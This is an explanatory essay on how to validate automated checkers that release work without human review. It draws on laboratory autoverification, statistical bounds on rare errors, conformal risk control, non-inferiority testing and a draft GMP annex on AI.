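# Validating automated checkers that release high-stakes work without human review

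## What an unattended checker does and how its errors are counted

Autoverification is the release of laboratory test results by software without a technologist reviewing them first. CLSI, an American standards body for medical laboratories, describes it as a process that accepts or rejects results for automatic delivery to a store of patient data. Some laboratories have used it for more than twenty years. In some settings, software now also renews prescriptions, reports scans as normal or deploys changes to running computer systems without a person reviewing them first. In each case, somebody has to show that the program is fit to replace the human reviewer.

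At the university hospital in Çanakkale, Turkey, whose laboratory runs around 270,000 tests a month, a program checks each potassium result from the analyser against a set of rules, described in Çinpolat (2026), *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time for clinical chemistry and immunoassay*. The laboratory's quality-control measurements must be in order, the analyser must have raised no warning, and the sample must not show too much haemolysis (burst red cells, which leak potassium into the tube). The result must lie inside the reference interval, roughly the range usual in healthy people, and within 14.4% of the patient's previous result if there is one from the last 90 days. There are a few more rules of this sort. If a result breaks any rule, it goes to a clinical biochemistry specialist, along with the name of the rule. Otherwise it goes into the record, and the next person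 to see it will usually be the doctor treating the patient.

A program that only advises might show a doctor some possible diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. American law exempts some software of this kind from medical-device regulation, and the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, lists the conditions. One is that the software should let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, rather than rely primarily on the recommendation. The exemption therefore depends on a person who can review the recommendation and disagree, and nobody in the Çanakkale laboratory can do that for the potassium result once it has passed the rules.

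### Release, hold or refer

A release gate is the point at which an item either goes through to use or stops. The checker is the software that examines the item there and decides whether to release it, using fixed rules like Çanakkale's, a trained classifier or a language model. Its decision is unattended when it takes effect before any person has reviewed the item. A gate doesn't need software, though. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international body for legal metrology, covers the general case, in which somebody measures a property of an item, such as the mercury in a sample of industrial waste water, and uses the measurement to decide whether the item meets a requirement.

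A checker can release an item, hold it, or refer it to a person. The Mayo Clinic's software holds a potassium result if the sample has too much haemolysis. The laboratory then collects fresh blood, while the patient's other results go out (Titus, 2022, in the pathology magazine CAP Today). The checker in Çanakkale refers any result that breaks a rule to a person.

Statisticians call referral the reject option, and it makes sense when a wrong decision does more harm than no decision. *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (2015) assigns a penalty of α to abstaining, 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. With two possible answers, abstaining is pointless if α is above ½, because a coin toss has an average penalty of only ½.

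The two errors a checker can make at a release gate rarely do equal harm. Suppose that releasing a defective item causes a loss of 1,000, holding a sound one causes a loss of 10, and referring any item to a person causes a loss of 1. Suppose also, generously, that the person is always right. If p is the probability that an item is defective, the expected loss is 1,000p from releasing it, 10(1 − p) from holding it and 1 from referring it. Releasing therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.1%, holding when p is above 90%, and referring in between. If the harm from releasing a defective item were ten times greater, the threshold for release would drop to 0.01%.

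A false release is an item that the checker let through but should have stopped, and a false hold is a sound item that it stopped. Metrologists call the risks of these errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, respectively. Referral counts as neither error, so a checker that refers every item makes no errors but also saves no work. An error rate therefore means little unless the release rate is reported with it.

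It also needs a unit, because counting test results and counting tubes can give quite different figures for the same checker. In Çanakkale the software released 71% of test results but only 21% of tubes, presumably because one tube serves several tests and a single broken rule is enough to require the specialist to review it.

The domain of a checker is the range of inputs, conditions and questions for which somebody has shown how it performs. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* points out that a rule comparing a result with the patient's last one can't be used when the patient is new. The system's other rules still apply, but new patients get fewer checks than returning ones, so an error rate measured on returning patients may not hold for new patients.

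### What the reviewer did besides applying the criteria

Human review has always been an imperfect standard. Çinpolat describes it as subjective and heavily reliant on experience. Titus reports that Darci Block, who co-directs Mayo's central laboratory, said its monotony tires operators and may cause errors. Software may well do better than human reviewers on the written criteria alone.

But the technologist also did work that those criteria did not cover. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months. One common method produces a curve as well as a number, and the reviewer has to check the curve for unknown or abnormal peaks, as *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* describes. A program that receives only the final number cannot do this check.

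Laboratories can turn habits like this into rules once somebody has noticed them. Krasowski, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center*, report rules that caught albumin readings higher than total protein. Such a result is impossible because albumin is part of total protein, and it usually points to too little sample or an air bubble. But nobody can write a rule for an anomaly that nobody has thought of. Human reviewers caught some of those too, because they could stop when something looked wrong.

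At Mayo, someone was still there to notice an error. After the laboratory upgraded its instruments, a technologist noticed that the software had not held a test that it should hold when haemolysis is present. A new instrument was sending a different haemolysis message, which nobody had added to the rules. The fault affected three tests. The software would not have raised an alarm, because its rules did not recognise the new message as a sign of haemolysis.

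Removing the reviewer therefore changes what a validation has to show. For an advisory tool, it can be enough that the tool and the reviewer perform well together, since the reviewer may catch some of the tool's mistakes, but every false release by an unattended checker goes straight into use. Staff also see only the items the checker stops, so they encounter its false holds but not its false releases. To find false releases, they have to look for them deliberately, for instance by examining a random selection of released items, called an audit sample.

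### One set of errors, three percentages

A hypothetical checker either releases or stops each item, with no referrals. It stops 97% of defective items and releases 80% of sound ones. The table shows its results for 100,000 items, first with 1% of them defective and then with 10%.

| | 1% defective | 10% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Defective items released | 30 of 1,000 | 300 of 10,000 |
| Sound items released | 79,200 of 99,000 | 72,000 of 90,000 |
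| All items released | 79,230 | 72,300 |
| Share of defects missed | 3% | 3% |
| Share of released items that are defective | 0.04% | 0.41% |
| Share of all items that are false releases | 0.03% | 0.30% |

In the first column, 3%, 0.04% and 0.03% all describe the same 30 items. A vendor would be right to advertise that 99.96% of released items are sound, and a critic would also be right to complain that the checker misses 3% of defects.

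The 3% is the share of defective items that the checker misses. It measures how well the checker detects defects, and in medical terms it is one minus the sensitivity. The 0.04% is the share of released items that are defective, which is the figure that matters to a doctor holding a released result. Medical statisticians call it the false omission rate, or one minus the negative predictive value. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* distinguishes the two measures by their place in a table of true states against test results, with sensitivity calculated from a row and predictive value from a column.

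The 0.03% is a share of everything submitted to the checker. A NASA measurement handbook calls this the unconditional false accept risk and lists a conditional risk separately. The unconditional risk is the one to use for adding up harm. If a laboratory with Çanakkale's 270,000 tests a month used this invented checker, and 1% of the results it checked were defective, it would send out 81 defective results a month.

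Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading here. The invented checker scores about 80% in the first column, while a program that released everything without checking it would score 99%.

In the second column, the checker is the same but the defect rate is higher, which makes a released item about eleven times as likely to be defective. The same effect occurs with real tests. *Screening for Alcohol Problems* reports figures for AUDIT, a questionnaire about drinking. When 10% of the population were at-risk drinkers, 2% of people with a negative result were at-risk drinkers, and when 20% of the population were, the figure was 4%.

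In general, if d is the defect rate, m the share of defects missed and r the share of sound items released, the share of released items that are defective is dm / (dm + (1 − d)r). Setting this share to the largest tolerable value and solving for d gives the highest defect rate at which the checker is good enough by this measure. *The Coronavirus Disease 2019 Spatial Care Path* does this for infection tests and calls the result a prevalence boundary. For the invented checker and a tolerance of one defective item per thousand released, the boundary is a defect rate of about 2.6%.

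All of this assumes that the 97% and the 80% stay put while the defect rate moves. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats such figures as stable for practical purposes, but grants that features of the study or the population can make them vary with prevalence. At a release gate that caveat probably deserves more weight. When defects go from 1% to 10% something has usually happened, perhaps a new supplier or a broken refrigerator, and the new defects may be of a kind that was absent from the test set. (How many test items it takes to establish a figure like 97% in the first place is a separate statistical problem.)

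### Three questions for the evidence

**Does the checker apply its criterion correctly?** This is the easiest of the three to test. Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society*, ask laboratories to begin with simulated cases. Staff enter values above, below and exactly at every limit, add absurd ages and missing results, and record whether the software would have released each case. A checker that passes has followed its rules, but the test doesn't show whether those rules are good.

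**Is the criterion the right one for the decision?** The doctor needs a potassium figure that reflects the patient's actual level. The rules in Çanakkale test whether the figure is unremarkable, which is close but not the same. Some collection tubes contain a potassium salt of EDTA, which stops blood clotting. If the salt gets into the wrong sample, it raises the measured potassium. The laboratory's alert for this contamination goes off when potassium is above 7 mmol/L and calcium, magnesium or a certain enzyme is low.

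If the patient's true potassium is dangerously low, a little contamination could raise the reading into the normal range. With no recent result for comparison, the potassium rules would let it pass. The specialist might still catch the error if the calcium from the same tube came up for review. Otherwise the checker would release a wrong result despite applying every rule correctly.

In the second phase of the Croatian procedure, staff compare the software's verdict on each result with a person's, and look most closely at results that the software passed and the person did not. The person's verdict serves as the reference standard, the best available verdict on the item, so the comparison does not reveal faults that both miss.

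A checker has domain match when the items it decides on in use resemble the ones it was tested on. Mayo's checker lost domain match when the new instrument arrived. The old rules were sound for the old messages, but their past success was no evidence that they would work on the new instrument's messages.

Block distinguishes dry testing, which runs simulated cases through the rules, from wet testing, in which staff order a test on a test patient and follow it through the whole system. Dry testing can cover nearly every scenario, but a simulated haemolysis message takes the form its author expects the instrument to send. Wet testing shows what the instrument actually sends, and Block thinks it would have helped find the fault. But it uses up reagents and specimens and can't reproduce every case. Rimac and colleagues want the system rechecked after any change to the algorithm or to the analytical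 side of the laboratory, and at least once a year to begin with.

### How much evidence is enough

Warrant is enough evidence to justify letting a checker's decision take effect unattended, given the harm a false release would do. It depends on how the checker is used, so a checker with the same error rates can have warrant in one use but not another. In the earlier example, a hospital may gladly accept 30 false releases in 100,000 in exchange for faster results if each leads to a repeat blood test, but that is probably far too many if each could lead to a fatal dose.

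Later detection also reduces the number of errors that can cause harm. If doctors spot 20 of the 30 as implausible and ask for a new sample before they treat anyone, ten can still cause harm. This only helps if somebody downstream checks the results while there is still time to act. A laboratory that corrects a wrong result in the record can't take back a drug that a nurse has already given because of it.

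*CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's scheme for describing medical software in billing codes, classifies autonomous software partly by how a physician can intervene. At the first level, a physician must accept or reject each recommendation. At the second, the software must allow a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it happens, for instance by sending an alert. At the third, the software starts the action itself and continues unless a physician steps in. Third-level decisions are unattended, and second-level decisions become unattended when nobody responds in time. For real-time release of laboratory results, Rimac and colleagues also insist on a way to stop the process at any moment, although this doesn't affect results already released.

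Laboratories disagree on whether software should release critical values, which are results so abnormal that the patient may need urgent treatment. The Çanakkale laboratory sends every critical value to a specialist, and the Croatian recommendations include the same rule. At the Iowa laboratory that Krasowski and colleagues describe, software releases a high percentage of them without human review. Both policies have some merit, because a wrong critical value can lead to harmful treatment and a correct one held for review can arrive too late.

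## What statistics can and cannot show about rare errors

### Tests that find no errors

Suppose a laboratory gives a checker 300 defective results and the checker stops all of them. It may still miss some defects, but the test limits how high its miss rate could plausibly be. If the checker misses a share p of defects and the items are independent, it stops all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is 4.9%, so a checker that misses more than 1% of defects would pass this test less than one time in twenty.

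The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications.

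| Upper limit on the error rate | Items needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

A test that allows no errors fails many good checkers. A checker with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 3,000 items. For a 90% chance, its error rate would have to be about 0.0035%, which is 28 times lower than the rate the test can establish. A team can allow one or two errors if it tests more items. One error raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 4.7/n and two raise it to about 6.3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes 4,700 or 6,300 items instead of 3,000. The team has to fix the number of items and the number of allowed errors before testing, because otherwise it could keep testing until the checker passed.

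### Finding enough defective items

To measure the share of defects missed, n must count only defective items. When 1% of items are defective, finding 300 defective ones means collecting about 30,000 items and determining whether each one is defective. Establishing an upper limit of 0.1% on the share missed would take about 300,000 items.

Checking subgroups separately multiplies the number of results needed. A laboratory that wants to establish the 1% limit for each of ten kinds of test needs 3,000 defective results, or 300,000 results in all if the defects are evenly spread, which they seldom are. If one kind of test accounts for 2% of the defects, the laboratory would have to collect 1.5 million results to find 300 defects in that kind of test, which is more than five months of the work in Çanakkale. Skipping the subgroups is also risky, because a checker can miss every defect in a subgroup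 that contains 1% of all defects and still miss only about 1% overall.

The items also have to be independent. If the 300 defective results came from 30 bad batches and the checker tends to catch or miss a whole batch at once, the test is closer to one with 30 items, and the upper limit is nearer 10% than 1%.

The obvious remedy is to add defective items to the test set, either from archives or by making them on purpose. This works well for measuring the miss rate, which depends only on the defective items. But the share of released items that are defective in the test then doesn't predict the share in live use. The hypothetical checker in the earlier table stops 97% of defective items and releases 80% of sound ones. If tested on 300 of each, it would release 9 defective items and 240 sound ones, so 3.6% of its releases would be defective, compared with 0.04% in live use with a 1% defect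 rate.

To get the live figure from an enriched test, the laboratory has to combine the two measured shares with the live defect rate, which it can only learn from a random sample of live items. That estimate is also uncertain. If staff examine 1,000 live items and find 10 defects, the defect rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. Multiplying the upper limits for the defect rate and for misses is safe but gives too high a figure, because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, combining such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

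More importantly, the added defects may differ from the live ones, because they come either from archives, which contain only defects that somebody noticed, or from simulations, which include only those that somebody thought of. An audit sample of live releases avoids this problem, but it must again be large.

### Why testing alone cannot establish extremely low rates

Some uses require error rates far below anything in the table. For example, civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that this requirement isn't extravagant, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

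They then ask what an observer with no prior knowledge of the software could conclude from a period of perfect operation. In their model of such an observer, software that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours would therefore require observing a billion first.

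Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion by classical methods in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would run for over a million years before failing, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce the first failure.

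Repairing software as it fails doesn't remove the need for long testing, because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time was 22 times the achieved mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Each repair can also introduce a new fault.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Many release gates are closer to this than to flight control, since a checker can often run through stored items much faster than new ones arrive. But someone must also determine whether each answer was right, and for most checkers this probably limits testing more than running time does. At one minute per item, reviewing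 300,000 items takes 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

So a patient laboratory can demonstrate an error rate of 0.01%, but not one in ten million. The British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite set a similar limit, under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at the most demanding safety level, while another part notes that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

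Adding a second checker can reduce how reliable each one needs to be. If each misses 1% of defects independently, together they miss 0.01%. Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming independence, because some inputs are hard for any program to handle correctly. In earlier experiments, using several separately written versions of the same program had helped, but much less than independence would imply.

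### Adding evidence from before the test

The main reply to this pessimism is that assessors usually know something before the test about how the developers built the software and how similar systems have performed. They can use Bayesian statistics to express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible error rates, and then update it with the test results. The updated distribution gives the probability that this particular checker is good enough. The classical 95% limit can't give that probability, because it describes only how often a bad checker would pass the test.

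The difficulty is that a complete prior contains far more detail than anyone has evidence for. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore asks for only a few statements and takes the worst result from all the priors that fit them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a statement of the form "I am θ sure that the error rate is at most ε", where ε is the developers' target. After n items with no errors, the probability that the error rate is at most p, for some p above ε, is then at least

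θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In this worst case, a checker that meets the target error rate p does so only narrowly, and one that misses the target has an error rate barely above p, where a test is least likely to detect the failure.

Take a checker with a target of 0.01% whose assessor wants to be 95% sure that the rate is at most 0.1%.

| Prior confidence that the checker meets its target | Items needed, with no errors |
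|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The classical test needs about 3,000, so the prior can reduce or increase the amount of testing needed. Zhao and colleagues' example of self-driving cars shows the same pattern on a larger scale. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show that the cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. No amount of driving can support a claim that the cars are more than a hundred times safer, because the assessor has stated no belief about fatality rates lower than that.

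Unsupported detail in an ordinary prior can greatly reduce the amount of testing a claim appears to need. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows this for the claim that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, establishing the claim takes 4,602 demands without a failure. Keeping only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assuming the worst case within them, raises the requirement to 46,861. The difference of more than 42,000 demands comes from the shape of the prior within those ranges, for which nobody had any evidence. A single failure raises the totals to 9,229 and 52,320. Under some sets of prior statements, no amount of later success can establish the claim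 after one failure.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be candid than conservative, because cautious upper limits can lead to worse decisions later. For example, a hospital that overstates a checker's error rate may keep a slow manual process that does more harm. The argument seems right for weighing options, but a worst-case estimate is more useful for judging whether the evidence supports a specific claim.

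Either way, the prior needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues mention simulation, verification of simple backup systems, and the historical share of similarly verified systems that turned out to have no safety faults. Evidence is easier to get for a short list of fixed rules, because staff can test the software at every limit, but these tests only support the belief that it applies its rules correctly. It is much harder to say what would justify 90% confidence in a trained classifier.

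A track record is the most natural candidate for prior evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for it. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor started with no knowledge of how often it works, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, a developer would need eight earlier checkers that all met the 0.01% target. Confirming that each one did takes about 30,000 items without an error, or 240,000 in total, and shortens the new test by some 2,200 items. If years of operation have already supplied those records, the developer avoids that extra testing, provided the new checker is similar enough to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products.

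The log also needs to record which type of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes, much as a checker releases or stops an item. In one of their scenarios, the assessor has ruled out a zero overall failure rate but accepts that the rate for any one type of failure could be zero. If the monitor then fails once and the log records the type, worst-case confidence drops to zero and never recovers. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the formula implies that a finite number of further successes would restore confidence. The less detailed log therefore gives a more optimistic result, and the same could happen with a release gate whose log doesn't distinguish false holds from false releases.

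### Comparing the checker with the reviewer it replaces

Nobody required the human reviewer to achieve an error rate of 0.001%, so it may be fairer to require only that the checker be about as good as the reviewer. A non-inferiority test can assess this. Before the test, the laboratory chooses a margin, which is the largest increase in errors it would accept. The checker passes if the confidence interval for the increase lies entirely below the margin. Some tests of whether a language model may replace human annotators also use a margin. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small enough test would show no significant difference even between a good checker and a bad one.

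Suppose the reviewer and the checker each examine the same 1,000 defective items. Both miss 26 of them, the reviewer alone misses another 24, and the checker alone misses another 28. The reviewer's miss rate is 5.0% and the checker's is 5.4%, a difference of 0.4 percentage points. This difference depends only on the 52 items that exactly one of them missed, and its standard error is about √52/1,000, or 0.72 points. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is therefore 0.4 + 1.96 × 0.72 = 1.8 points. The checker passes if the allowed margin over the reviewer's miss rate is 2 points, but fails if it is 1 point.

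The margin is therefore crucial, but a margin in percentage points is hard to judge until it is converted into harm. If a laboratory runs 270,000 tests a month and 1% of the results are defective, it produces 2,700 defective results a month. A margin of 2 percentage points on those results allows up to 54 more false releases a month than the reviewer would make. If the laboratory could accept only 10 more, the margin would have to be 0.37 points.

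A smaller margin requires a larger test. If the checker is really as good as the reviewer, the number of defective items needed for a 90% chance of passing is about 10.5 times the share of those items on which exactly one of them errs, divided by the square of the margin. With that share at 5.2%, a 2-point margin needs about 1,400 defective items and a 0.37-point margin about 40,000. At a 1% defect rate, finding 40,000 defective items means collecting four million items. A laboratory that sets the margin to fit a test it can afford is reasoning backwards, because the margin should determine the size of the test.

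Passing the test also means less if the reviewer was poor, or performed worse in the study than at work. The allowed margins can also add up across versions. If a laboratory replaces its checker five times and each new version is up to 2 percentage points worse than the last, the miss rate could climb from 5% to 15% without any version failing its test. Comparing each version with the original reviewer's results prevents this.

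### Setting a referral threshold

So far we have treated the checker as fixed, with a result of pass or fail. Many checkers instead produce a score, and the laboratory can choose a threshold above which it releases items and refer the rest. Machine-learning researchers call this selective classification. Even a mediocre checker may be reliable on the items it scores highest, and some methods for choosing the threshold come with a guarantee.

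This example uses a calibration set of 19 items, each with a score and a known true state. Five are defective, with scores of 12, 31, 48, 67 and 83. The 14 sound items score 25, 40, 55, 60, 64, 71, 74, 78, 85, 88, 90, 93, 95 and 97. The laboratory wants false releases to be at most 10% of all items, a very lax limit chosen to suit such a small example.

| Release scores above | Items released | False releases | (False releases + 1)/20 | Share of released items that are defective |
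|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 | 2 | 15% | 14% |
| 67 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 78 | 7 | 1 | 10% | 14% |
| 83 | 6 | 0 | 5% | 0% |

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes conformal risk control as a way to control the expected value of a loss that moves in one direction as a threshold changes. For each threshold, the method counts the false releases in the calibration set, adds one as if the next item were sure to be a false release, and divides by the number of calibration items plus one. It then selects the lowest threshold at which the result is no more than 10%. Here, that threshold releases every item with a score above 67.

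The next item has at most a 10% chance of becoming a false release, because it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined set. Lowering the limit to 5% would raise the threshold to 83. With a limit of 1%, the checker could release nothing, because the calculation gives 1/20, or 5%, even with no false releases. Reaching 1% takes at least 99 calibration items.

This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the laboratory might have drawn. An unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low, which the laboratory would then keep using. A method called Learn then Test gives a stronger guarantee, that the chosen threshold will keep the false release rate within the limit with, say, 95% probability. It starts from the strictest threshold and calculates the probability of seeing so few false releases if the true rate were 10%. If that probability is below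 5%, the threshold passes and the method tests the next lower one, stopping at the first failure.

With these 19 items, the procedure stops at once and the checker must refer everything. Even if none of the items were falsely released, a checker with a 10% false-release rate would have a 0.9¹⁹, or 14%, chance of that result. Getting this probability below 5% would take 29 items without a false release, the same number the zero-failure bound gives.

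Both calculations limit false releases as a share of all items. The doctor needs to know the defective share of released items, shown in the last column of the table, and this can rise as the checker gets stricter. Raising the threshold from 67 to 78 increases it from 10% to 14%, because the checker now refers three sound items it had released and still releases the bad one. Basic conformal risk control doesn't apply to a measure that behaves this way. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) offers guarantees for both this measure and the number of items the checker accepts. These guarantees still require enough data, since six releases with no defects, as in the last row, are consistent with a defective share of up to 39%.

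### When live items differ from the calibration items

All of these guarantees depend on exchangeability, which means that the calibration and live items would be just as probable in any other order, so nothing systematic separates the two groups. In practice, the mix of items, the kinds of defect and the meaning of the scores have to stay the same.

Suppose a new instrument starts to produce defective results that score 95, and these make up 15% of live items. The checker releases them all because they score above the threshold of 67. More than 15% of all items are now false releases, although the laboratory followed the method correctly and its limit was 10%. The calculation does not reflect this change because it uses only the old items.

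Covariate shift occurs when the mix of inputs changes but the right verdict for each kind of input does not. Researchers can partly correct for it by weighting the calibration items. If new patients made up 10% of the calibration set and make up 30% of live patients, each new patient counts three times and each returning patient about 0.78 times. Weighting makes the sample less informative. A set of 1,000 items weighted this way provides about as much information as 690 unweighted ones, and if new patients came to make up 90% of live patients, it would provide only as much as about 120. Weighting cannot correct for new patients if the calibration set has none.

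Recent work extends this approach but keeps its main condition, that the weights are known. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves a guarantee under shift that remains valid however long the calibration data accumulate, but it takes the weights as given. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) covers measures like the awkward one above, but notes that a finite-sample guarantee for a threshold chosen from the data would also have to control errors in estimating the weights and choosing the threshold. The joint certificate for selective decisions is not claimed to be robust to shift. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) reviews methods for streaming data and finds that their guarantees generally hold only in the long run, or for finite samples if the target is relaxed.

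Weighting the old data would not have helped with the haemolysis message at Mayo, because the new instrument sent something that the old data did not contain. Weighting can correct for a known change in the mix of items, but a laboratory still has to notice the change, and it needs fresh, correctly labelled items to find out its effect.

Conservative Bayesian inference has the same problem when an assessor carries evidence from one setting to another, because even modest doubt about whether the settings match can require more testing than the original setting did. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, enough for the claim above, and then moves to a second city. If the assessor is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs another 19 million miles there. At 80%, it needs 170 million. Comparing that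 with the original 69 million is slightly unfair, because the assessor had a strong prior belief about safety in the first city but has only a belief about how the two cities compare to go on in the second.

### When the reference standard is wrong

Every figure so far depends on knowing which items are really defective. Reference standards are sometimes wrong too, and when defects are rare, even a few good items wrongly labeled defective can badly distort the estimate.

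The invented checker released 79,230 of 100,000 items, and 30 of the released items were defective. Suppose that a reviewer examines all the released items, recognises 90% of defects and wrongly labels 0.1% of sound items defective. The reviewer finds 27 of the 30 false releases, but also labels 79 sound items defective. The apparent share of defective releases is therefore 106 in 79,230, or 0.134%, when the true share is 0.038%. The reviewer's errors also inflate the apparent miss rate. If the same reviewer had examined all 100,000 items, 999 would be labelled defective. The checker would have released 106 of those, so it would appear to miss 10.6% of defects instead of 3%.

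If the reviewer's own error rates are known, there is a correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The reviewer's sensitivity here is 0.9, and the specificity, the share of sound items the reviewer accepts, is 0.999. The formula gives 0.00034/0.899, or 0.038%, as it should.

However, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If the reviewer's specificity were 99.95%, the same observations would mean a true share of 0.093%, about two and a half times as high. If it were 99.85%, the formula would give a negative number. To use the correction on rare errors, a laboratory has to know its reviewer's false-alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and measuring that rate is also a rare-error problem.

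Having a second expert look again at only the items on which the checker and reviewer disagreed removes false alarms. But it can only raise the measured agreement, because nobody looks again at the items that both got wrong.

Errors that both the checker and the reviewer miss are the more dangerous kind. Correcting for the reviewer's misses requires knowing what share of the defects that got past the checker the reviewer would recognise, and these defects are probably harder than average to spot. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, finding no defects among 3,000 released items limits the defective share to 0.2%, not 0.1%. If the reviewer recognises none of them, no sample, however large, can limit that share. The contaminated potassium sample described earlier could be such a case, because the figure passes the rules and a specialist who sees only that figure would accept it too.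 Finding the error takes different evidence, such as a fresh sample from the same patient.

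## Defining a checker's domain and showing that it covers the decisions

A test result applies only to items like the ones tested, so someone has to describe those items before anyone can compare them with the items the checker receives in use. Regulated industries keep this description in a file with the test results, where inspectors can read it. The file can't prove that the description is complete, but it shows which conditions the testers considered and what they promised before they saw the results.

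### A draft procedure for medicine factories

PIC/S's *Annex 22* sets out such a file in six pages. PIC/S is a cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates, and the annex, a July 2025 draft, would add rules on artificial intelligence to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards medicine factories must meet. The draft covers models that learned their function from data and are used in "critical" applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

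Suppose a factory fills glass vials with an injectable drug and a camera photographs each sealed vial. A trained classifier accepts or rejects the vial, and nobody looks at the accepted ones. Under the draft, the factory first describes the classifier's task and its inputs, including "all common and rare variations". These variations might include glass from two suppliers, three fill volumes, condensation after cold storage and a lamp that dims with age. The factory also lists known limitations and possible erroneous inputs. An expert in the process takes responsibility for the description, and the factory approves it before acceptance testing starts.

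This description covers only the variations that somebody thought of, and it can be wrong. For example, the validator that passed a faulty update at the security firm CrowdStrike in July 2024 worked from a definition with 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Comparing the description with a random sample of live photographs would be a sensible check.

Next, the factory divides the inputs into subgroups, for example by site, equipment, material, or defect type and severity. It then chooses performance measures and sets a pass mark for each, which must be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. In this invented example, human inspectors and the classifier examine the same 1,000 defective vials.

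| Defect | Defective vials | Inspectors miss | Classifier misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 900 | 180 | 45 |
| Crack | 100 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 185 | 75 |

The classifier catches 92.5% of the defects and the inspectors catch 81.5%, so it easily passes on the total. But it lets through six times as many cracked vials as the inspectors do, and a crack can admit bacteria. The draft says only that pass marks "may differ" between subgroups, so a factory could perhaps set one overall mark and still claim to comply. Applying the rule separately to each serious type of defect would be safer for an unattended checker.

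To show that it has met the rule, a factory must also know its inspectors' error rate. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, claims that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate, though he offers no survey to support this.

### Keeping the test separate from the training

The test data should represent the full range of intended use and include every subgroup, with enough items in each for adequate statistical confidence. The draft doesn't give a numerical threshold for "adequate", so the factory has to work out the sample size from the harm a false release could do. Confirming the labels may require several experts or a laboratory test. The factory must document and justify any data it leaves out. The draft discourages generating test data with AI.

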